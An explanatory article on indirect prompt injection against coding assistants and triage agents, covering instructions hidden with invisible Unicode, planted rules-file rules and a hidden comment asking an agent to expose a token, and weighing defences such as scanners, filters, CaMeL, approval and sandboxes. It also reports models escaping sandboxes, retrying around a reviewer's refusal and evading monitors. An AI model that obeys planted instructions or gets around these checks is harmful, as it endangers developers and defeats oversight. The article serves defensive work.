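A scanner works on the stored characters, so it doesn't matter how a program displays them. A project can run one on every pull request and block the merge until someone has checked it, which protects maintainers who wouldn't have opened the file. Scanning is fast enough for this. The detector that Nakibly and Babo built and released processed about 4,300 issues, pull requests and comments a second on one laptop-class machine, without calling a model.

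False alarms are a bigger obstacle. The researchers found invisible Unicode in 1,777 of two million READMEs, but only one of those 1,777 contained a message to an agent reading it. A scanner that flagged every README with invisible Unicode would be right about 0.06 percent of the time. The researchers' detector already skipped some harmless cases, such as single zero-width characters between words, so a cruder scanner would probably do worse.

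That figure makes the alarm look more burdensome than it would be for most projects. Only about one README in 1,125 would set it off, so many maintainers would never see it. False alarms would mainly affect people who write in Persian or another language that needs invisible characters, who would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

A better scanner would raise an alarm only if the characters decode into a message. It would try the known ways of encoding text in tag characters, variation selectors and zero-width characters. One joiner in a Persian word yields a single bit, and the selector after an emoji yields a single byte, so neither spells anything. A few flag emoji do decode into text. The Scottish flag, for example, is a black flag followed by tag characters that spell "gbsct" and an end marker. To avoid false alarms on these flags, a scanner can recognise the pattern or require a longer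 message.

This rule would flag only a few kinds of README among the 1,777: the one with a message to an agent, some demonstrations in repositories about attacking AI, and automatically generated lists that contain copies of a well-known jailbreak. Nakibly and Babo don't give the total. If it were 20, 5 percent of the alarms would be right, almost 90 times the earlier rate; if it were 100, 1 percent would be. Either way, the alarm could include the decoded sentence, which a maintainer can judge in seconds, whereas most people would learn nothing useful from a notice that only mentions U+200C in a file.

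The scanner would miss any encoding it didn't try, and an attacker can swap the characters that stand for 0 and 1 or invent a new scheme. But the model also has to decode the message, and an unfamiliar scheme is less likely to work without a visible hint. Attackers can also avoid special characters. The README that told language models to buy a token had its instruction in hexadecimal digits inside an HTML comment, which a search for invisible Unicode would miss.

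MITRE ATT&CK treats prevention as difficult and recommends detection instead. Its detection strategies look for a script with many invisible characters that decodes them and then starts a process or opens a connection. That suits GlassWorm, which carried its own decoder, but a planted instruction needs no such script because the model decodes it. For planted instructions, Graves suggests flagging an assistant that writes code to turn Unicode characters back into letters. Programmers sometimes have legitimate reasons to write such code, so this too would produce false alarms.

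A scan before merging also protects only the project that runs it. A developer who downloads a stranger's repository has no reason to trust its checks and would have to scan the files again before starting the assistant.

### Why normalisation leaves the characters in place

*Unicode normalisation*, which gives equivalent text a single encoding, does not remove invisible characters. The NFC form combines a letter and a separate accent into one accented character. The NFKC form also replaces variants, such as the full-width Latin letters used in East Asian typography, with the ordinary letters. Both forms leave tag characters, zero-width characters and variation selectors unchanged because these have no ordinary equivalent. For example, "Reply VIOLET" written in tag characters is still the same 12 tag characters after NFKC.

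Published methods for preparing text treat the removal of hidden characters as a separate step from normalisation. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes software for cleaning up digitised books, applies NFC normalisation and then deletes zero-width spaces. *L3Cube-MahaPOS* (2026), a dataset for the Indian language Marathi, applies NFC and then decides which joiners to keep. Neither second step would be needed if normalisation had already removed the characters. This evidence comes from practice rather than from the wording of the Unicode standard, but the two projects had unrelated aims and no reason to add a useless step.

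Deleting characters by Unicode category also leaves gaps. A filter based on the 130 invisible characters in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* would miss the right-to-left override, which the researchers left out because it changes the layout. It would also miss messages encoded in variation selectors, which Unicode classes as marks rather than control or format characters.

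*Antares-Smaug* (2026) describes a more thorough filter. It applies NFKC, deletes format characters, control characters and variation selectors, and then replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, which NFKC doesn't do. The researchers also built a narrower filter from four known kinds of attack and finalized its code before they had results for the other kinds. It removed most of the attacks it was designed for and a much smaller share of the rest. A list of forbidden characters is likely to have the same weakness, since it is based on the attacks its author knew about.

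### What current products remove

GitHub's MCP server lets assistants fetch issues, pull requests and files. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server now removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text in code blocks from issues and pull requests by default, before they reach the model. The removal is broad. In a copy of the server's test file on Glama, the tests put a zero-width non-joiner, direction marks, a soft hyphen or tag characters between "Hello" and "World", and pass only if the result is "HelloWorld".

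The documentation for Copilot's cloud agent is vaguer. GitHub says it filters "hidden characters" from user input, but its only example is an HTML comment. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* defines them as characters that GitHub.com doesn't render. That should cover tag and zero-width characters, but neither page mentions them by name. Anthropic's GitHub Action, which runs Claude on issues and pull requests, also strips HTML comments and invisible characters, though its documentation warns that new bypasses may emerge.

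The security company Zscaler filters the output of its own MCP server, because administrators can type anything into fields such as rule descriptions. According to Zscaler's *Output Sanitization*, the server strips zero-width characters, including the joiner, from every string in every result.

These filters cover issues, comments and tool results. None is documented as cleaning a rules file in a developer's own copy of a project, where Karliner hid the message in 2025.

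OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to publish a list of the invisible characters that their models' interfaces remove. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* relays tests from September 2025 by the security company FireTail, in which ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude removed tag characters while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek processed them. These results are second-hand and more than a year old. Rehberger also later succeeded with tag characters in a Claude Code skill, so the Claude result may not apply to every product built on Claude.

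trackr.live adds a practical warning about logs. If a company's software cleans a request before recording it, investigators can no longer see that anyone attempted an attack. The software should store the original text somewhere the model won't read it.

### What blanket removal breaks

Most invisible characters are in text for good reasons, and deleting them can turn a flag emoji into a plain black flag or leave words misspelt.

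| Characters | Ordinary use | Likely effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales | A plain black flag |
| Variation selectors | Choosing a coloured emoji or a plain symbol | The wrong style |
| Zero-width space | Word breaks in Thai, Khmer and Myanmar text | Poor line breaks |
| Zero-width non-joiner | Persian spelling, some Indic letter shapes | Misspelt or altered words |
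| Zero-width joiner | Some Indic letter shapes, combined emoji | Altered letters, an emoji that splits into several |
| Bidirectional controls | Arabic or Hebrew mixed with English | Words in the wrong order |

Removing hidden characters damages Persian text most visibly. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives the example of *mi-ravam*, "I go", whose standard spelling has a zero-width non-joiner between the prefix and the verb. Without it, the two parts run together. Arabic has a similar problem. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) examines which invisible characters someone could add to text in different languages without harm, and rules out the zero-width joiner and non-joiner in Arabic and in scripts that combine consonants into single shapes.

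Context can sometimes show whether to keep or remove a hidden character. *L3Cube-MahaPOS* kept joiners that change how a Marathi word looks and deleted the redundant ones. *Institutional Books* deleted all zero-width spaces, despite their use in Thai and Khmer, because the scanning software had inserted them inconsistently.

Removing hidden characters can also damage the files a coding assistant edits. Suppose the library's website has a file of Persian translations, and the harness deletes the joiners before the model receives it. If the assistant rewrites the whole file to add one phrase, it may save misspelt versions of all the others. If it instead quotes the old line and supplies a new one, the quoted line won't match the file, so the edit may fail. The failed edit is less harmful because the developer will notice it.

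Graves therefore recommends that filters target the patterns that encodings use rather than delete whole categories of characters. A filter could delete long runs of zero-width characters and any tag characters outside a valid flag emoji, but keep a single joiner between two Persian letters. A stricter policy may make sense for rules files. These mostly contain build commands and notes on the code, so many teams would lose little if the assistant refused to load one with unexplained invisible characters until someone had checked it.

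### Filtering at the tokenizer

Graves regards filtering out hidden characters at the tokenizer as the most robust defence, because they would never reach the model from any source. Only the model's provider, or someone who runs an open model, can add such a filter. Graves didn't test one.

The argument is strong for a chatbot but weaker for a coding assistant, whose tools can read files from disk. A visible comment could ask the assistant to run a short script that decodes the rest of the file. The script would print the message in ordinary letters, which the tokenizer would pass on like any other output. However, this attack requires a visible request, which a reviewer could notice.

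A model that never receives hidden characters also can't warn the developer about them. Claude Code at first followed the instructions hidden in Rehberger's altered skill, but when he repeated the demonstration on 10 February 2026, it detected the tag characters and refused. If a tokenizer filter had removed those characters, Claude Code would have used the skill normally and left the attacker's text in place for the next assistant, which might have no filter. The provider would therefore also need to report the deletion.

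### Removing everything hidden or only what outsiders wrote

The same choice arises with HTML comments. Removing them all stopped every attack that Nakibly and Babo replayed, but it would also prevent projects' own agents from coordinating through them.

Nakibly and Babo instead recommend that software remove hidden text written by outsiders and keep hidden text written by the project's own members and bots. They didn't test such a filter, but their figures on who wrote the hidden text give a rough idea of what it would remove.

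| Hidden text that the filter keeps | Attacks removed | Coordination messages kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 of 43 | 0 of 1,519 |
| From accounts GitHub labels as owner, member or collaborator, and from the project's bots | about 30 of 43 | 1,188 of 1,519 |
| The same, plus project leads whom GitHub labels only as contributors | about 30 of 43 | 1,487 of 1,519 |

The last two rows differ because GitHub labels organisation members as contributors if their membership is private. The researchers identified these people from the projects' commit histories, and an automatic filter would have to do the same. Trusting every contributor would be simpler but riskier, since a single accepted change earns someone the label.

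The 13 attacks that would remain came from repository owners, including the 11 nearly identical issues from one account. They targeted the agents of other people who came to work on those repositories. Filtering by author relies on the project's members being trustworthy, so it protects maintainers from outsiders but does not protect a developer who has just downloaded a malicious project. The same applies to a hidden message in a rules file, since the project's maintainers may have written it.

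GitHub's MCP server has a stricter option called "lockdown mode". GitHub says that in public repositories, this mode passes on only items from users with push access, meaning permission to change the code. It returns an error when asked for an outsider's issue and omits outsiders' comments from the results. Copilot's cloud agent likewise never receives comments from users without write access. Because these restrictions depend on permissions rather than on how text is hidden, they also keep out outsiders' readable instructions. However, a triage agent in lockdown mode can't read the outsiders' bug reports it is there to sort.

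Warnings, scans and character filters have no effect on a readable instruction. If the library project's AGENTS.md says in plain letters that all times must go through openhours-demo, these tools find no hidden characters to highlight, decode or delete, and the model receives the rule as the attacker wrote it.

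## Limiting what a readable instruction can do

Some defences make a model less likely to follow a readable planted instruction, such as the openhours-demo rule. Others limit the damage the model can do when it does follow one.

### Training models to rank instructions

Codex ranks system, developer, user and assistant messages, but the ranking works only as far as OpenAI has trained its models to follow it. AI companies typically train a model on many conversations in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text, and reward it for obeying the higher-ranked text. They also have to reward it for finishing legitimate work, since a model that ignored everything below the system message would be useless.

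OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks planted in third-party content, up from 96.23 percent. The share that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, or by a factor of about 18. Astra also resisted 99.99 percent of attempts by a user to override higher-ranked instructions.

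OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and testing, so these figures mainly measure how well Astra resists a kind of attacker it was trained against. The company kept some attackers out of training for its jailbreak tests, but it describes no such precaution for the injection figures.

Ranking instructions also helps only when they conflict. The rule about openhours-demo doesn't contradict anything the developer said, so a model that ranks instructions perfectly could still follow it. A rules file often has the same rank as the developer's request, which is probably one reason *GitInject*'s attacks worked so much better in rules files than in a description.

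### Marking text from outside

A harness can also label outside text more conspicuously. Microsoft calls its version *spotlighting*, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it among Microsoft's defences. In the simplest form, the harness puts delimiters around the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. A stronger form inserts a marker between all the words, so that every part of the passage is marked as outside text.

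Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) that spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT models from over 50 percent to under 2 percent. But in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, including spotlighting, and achieved success rates above 90 percent against most of them.

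Marking text as untrusted also works badly for rules files. If the harness marks AGENTS.md as untrusted and the model treats it that way, the model ignores the project's build commands and coding conventions along with any malicious rule.

### Injection rates in the 2026 system cards

The security company Gray Swan tests how well models resist planted instructions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish results from its benchmark. To test Astra with its safeguards switched on, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held earlier in 2026. The attacks covered coding, other tool use and computer use, and aimed to cause harms such as data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the scenarios. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0 percent.

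According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant than Opus 5. But Anthropic also warns in the card that in at least some settings, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

Opus 5 did well on the Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's attack success rates of 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts.

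| Model | Test | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, mixed tasks | 15 | No | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, mixed tasks | 15 | No | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, Anthropic's card | 15 | No | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, Anthropic's card | 200 | Yes | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, Anthropic's card | 200 | Yes | 78.6% |

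Astra's 8.5 percent and Opus 5's 2.0 percent aren't directly comparable. Sol's rate within 15 attempts is 20.0 percent in Anthropic's card and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's, so the two companies evidently used different attacks or settings. A crude adjustment, scaling Astra's result by the ratio of Sol's two scores, would put it at about 6 percent on Anthropic's version, still three times Opus 5's rate.

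The only row in the table about coding alone is from February 2026, when VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attack attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic lists this test in the model's system card under robustness against adaptive attackers, which makes the result more impressive than a zero against a fixed list of attacks. The same model did far worse when operating software through a graphical interface, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

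Even the coding result provides little evidence about semantic hijacking. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, a model of the same generation, often imported Wang and colleagues' planted packages. An assistant could follow a bad rule about packages and still get a perfect score on a test that only checks for stolen data or destroyed files.

### How a low rate adds up

An outsider whose issue fails to fool a triage agent can open another one. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2 percent, that chance is 3 percent for 15 attempts, 18 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 500.

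Real attack attempts aren't independent of each other, as older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark.

| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is too high because the 4.7 percent is an average over scenarios of different difficulty. Suppose that 37 percent of the scenarios are immune, and that in the other 63 percent each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success. Across all scenarios, the chance of at least one success is then 4.7 percent after one attempt, 34 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100. These figures match the measurements almost exactly. Real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly, but the example shows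 why further attempts eventually add little, because after 100 the attack has already succeeded in nearly every scenario where it can.

Opus 5 shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Its measured rate within 15 attempts is 2.0 percent, below the predicted 3 percent, although some of the uncertainty comes from rounding in the 0.2 percent figure.

An attacker who learns from each failure can have the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can't measure this. It matters most for agents that answer in public, where an outsider can see how the agent reacted before trying again. Someone who plants a rule in a stranger's project usually can't see the agent's reaction.

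If 1,000 developers install the same poisoned template and each faces a 0.2 percent risk, the expected number of victims is two, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the developers all receive the same text, and many use the same model, so their outcomes may be correlated. The most likely result could then be no victims, with a small chance of hundreds.

### Detectors that read the context

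A separate model can check text before the assistant reads it, or check an action before the harness carries it out. The detectors in the PackHallu study checked text and had trouble telling malicious rules from ordinary ones. Checking actions avoids part of that problem, because a command to upload a password file looks suspicious whatever prompted it.

Codex has an action check called Auto-review. When the assistant requests certain commands that would run outside the sandbox, a second model reviews them for safety. It blocks any command it judges unsafe and tells the assistant not to try anything substantively similar.

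OpenAI tested what models do after such a refusal. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5 percent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. OpenAI built the test after training Astra, so Astra was not trained on it. The test measures whether an assistant accepts a refusal, not how often Auto-review refuses the right things.

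Anthropic's figures for the graphical interface better show how much a layer of safeguards adds. According to VentureBeat, safeguards cut an attacker's success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. That is a reduction of about a quarter, but the attacker still has better than even odds.

Newer browser results look much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent. It also may not carry over to coding assistants, because a browser agent doesn't load rules files or install packages.

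A detector that reads the attacker's text can be fooled by the same story as the assistant, because it has no more evidence about whether, for example, company policy really requires a backup. If the provider makes the detector stricter, it will block more legitimate backups.

Running a second model also costs money. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work outside the company for misaligned behaviour, and says this has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to try.

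### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

*CaMeL*, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, tries to give a guarantee instead of a lower probability. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a developer asks an assistant to summarise the newest issue and email the summary to Ana, a maintainer:

1. One model sees the developer's request but not the issue. It writes a short program that fetches the issue, has it summarised and emails the result to Ana.
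2. A second model reads the issue and writes the summary. It has no tools, so an instruction in the issue can affect the summary but can't make the model send anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, which might for example forbid sending text from a private file to an outside address.

A planted instruction to email the project's passwords to a stranger would fail here, however convincing it is, because the program has no step that sends that email. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as email, banking and travel booking, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the legitimate tasks with this protection, compared with 84 percent for a system without it.

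CaMeL would probably limit a coding assistant more, because the next step in a refactoring job depends on what the files contain and which tests fail, so a model can't plan much of the work before reading them. CaMeL also doesn't make the content itself trustworthy. The email goes to Ana, but an attacker may have made the summary describe a serious bug as a spelling mistake.

Rules files are a problem here too. If the planning model reads AGENTS.md as part of the developer's instructions, the openhours-demo rule becomes part of the trusted program. If only the second model reads it, the file can no longer guide the work.

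Microsoft's FIDES uses information flow control, a related idea in which software tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. According to PYMNTS, FIDES prevents indirect prompt injection deterministically. As with CaMeL, that guarantee depends on someone labelling the sources correctly.

### Asking a person first

Human approval means that an action the model requests runs only after a person agrees to it. It works best if the harness enforces it, because a model that has accepted a planted instruction may not request approval.

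OpenAI tested a weaker form, in which written instructions tell the model when to stop and ask. The tests used realistic workplace software with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, so they measured unintended harm in general, not just planted attacks. With the written policy, Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8 to 8.0 percent. Astra was already more careful without the policy and gained little from it. Its rate of harmful outcomes fell from 3.4 to 3.0 percent, and its rate of data leaks was practically unchanged (4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it).

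These figures don't measure how well people judge the requests. Suppose a developer approves 50 commands a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. On average, the developer would approve harmless commands for about 200 working days before seeing a malicious one, and by then approval can become a habit. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic recognises this problem, called *approval fatigue*, in which constant requests can lead people to pay less attention to what they authorise.

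Liu and colleagues note that developers often turn approval off to avoid the interruptions. Developers who leave it on still depend on the dialog appearing before an attack takes effect, and Liu and colleagues list several flaws in real products that let the attack take effect first.

Approval requests are most useful when they are rare and give the person something specific to check. If a coding assistant asks to install openhours-demo, the developer can look up that name. Requests to approve routine test runs, repeated dozens of times in an afternoon, are less useful because they give the developer nothing similar to look up.

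### Sandboxes and fewer permissions

Claude Code's sandbox restricts which files and folders commands can reach and which network connections they can open, as Exame explains. The surrounding software enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model acts on a planted instruction that claims to permit more. The assistant can work within the limits without asking, so a person has fewer decisions to make.

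This only works if the limits are tight and the software enforces them correctly. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2.

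Another Anthropic evaluation, Siren, used routine tasks and found lower rates of 25.8 percent for Mythos 5 and between 0.6 and 1.6 percent for the newest models. Both tests measure how often models overstep while trying to finish a job, with no attacker involved. They are relevant here because a model that looks for ways around a barrier on its own may do the same when a planted instruction gives it a reason. The newest rates may be somewhat too low, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and it might behave differently without that suspicion.

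According to Exame, Anthropic's documentation says that model behaviour is not a security control and advises users to limit network access to the destinations an agent needs. Even then, permission to connect to a destination covers everything the agent might do there, including actions the user did not intend.

Liu and colleagues, who built AIShellJack, found that restricting the terminal was not enough to stop the attacks. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes a similar result for three vendors' agents. A researcher found that individually reasonable decisions could together expose secrets.

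Removing a permission is more dependable than supervising its use. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) presents two rules of thumb for deciding what to remove. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak data after a single successful injection. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of three similar properties unless a human approves the agent's actions. In Meta's version, the third property also covers the ability to change things.

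An agent that reads public issues is always exposed to untrusted content. Without human approval, Meta's rule therefore bars it from combining access to private data with the ability to change things or communicate externally. The third property is useful because it covers changes as well as communication, and an agent that can change code may do serious damage even if it has no private data to leak.

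### The same injection against a labelling agent

Suppose the library project uses an agent to label new issues as "bug", "question" or "duplicate". A stranger opens an issue with a planted instruction, and the model follows it completely. The project could have set up the agent in four ways:

| Holds the website's publishing key | Can change the code | What the attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Altered code and a key that works until someone revokes it |
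| Yes | No | The key, if the agent has any way to send or publish it |
| No | Yes | Altered code, which may reach visitors if nobody reviews it |
| No | No | A wrong label |

With both permissions, the stranger could change the opening hours, add a script to every page or keep the key for later. The maintainers would have to replace the key and check every change made since the issue arrived.

In the safest version, the model receives the text of the issue and returns one word. It has no shell, network access or credentials. An ordinary program checks that the word is one of the three permitted labels and uses its own credentials to apply it. An attacker can still get a real bug labelled "duplicate", and a maintainer may overlook the bug for a while, but correcting the label takes a few seconds.

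The injection succeeded equally in all four cases. Better training might have made such successes rarer, but only the permissions changed what an attacker could gain from them.

Nakibly and Babo found a real attack of this kind on Google's Gemini CLI project. In July 2026, someone opened what looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys. In a hidden comment, they cited a made-up maintenance mode and told the project's agent for finding duplicate issues to copy the workflow's access token to a place where a later step could expose it. The study didn't establish whether the attack worked, but it couldn't have worked against an agent without a token or a shell.

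Limiting an agent's permissions is especially valuable for triage, where projects tend to use small, cheap models like the one that followed the instructions in some of the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay. A project can remove the agent's key without waiting for a more resistant model.

The restricted agent is also less useful. It can't run the program to reproduce a bug, and it can't recognise a duplicate unless the harness gives it older issues to compare. The maintainers could have a second agent reproduce bugs on a disposable machine with no secrets, but they would then have two systems to maintain.

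They would also have to watch what other software does with the labels. If the label "bug" automatically starts a coding agent that can change the website, a stranger who controls the label can decide when that agent runs and what it reads. A wrong label could then do harm even though the labelling agent has no permissions of its own.

A coding assistant needs more access than a labelling agent because its job is to change code. The library's developer could still run it without the publishing key, limit it to one folder and block all network connections except to a package registry. If openhours-demo turned out to be malicious, these limits would protect the developer's other files while the assistant worked. They would not keep the package out of the website, where it would run outside the sandbox.
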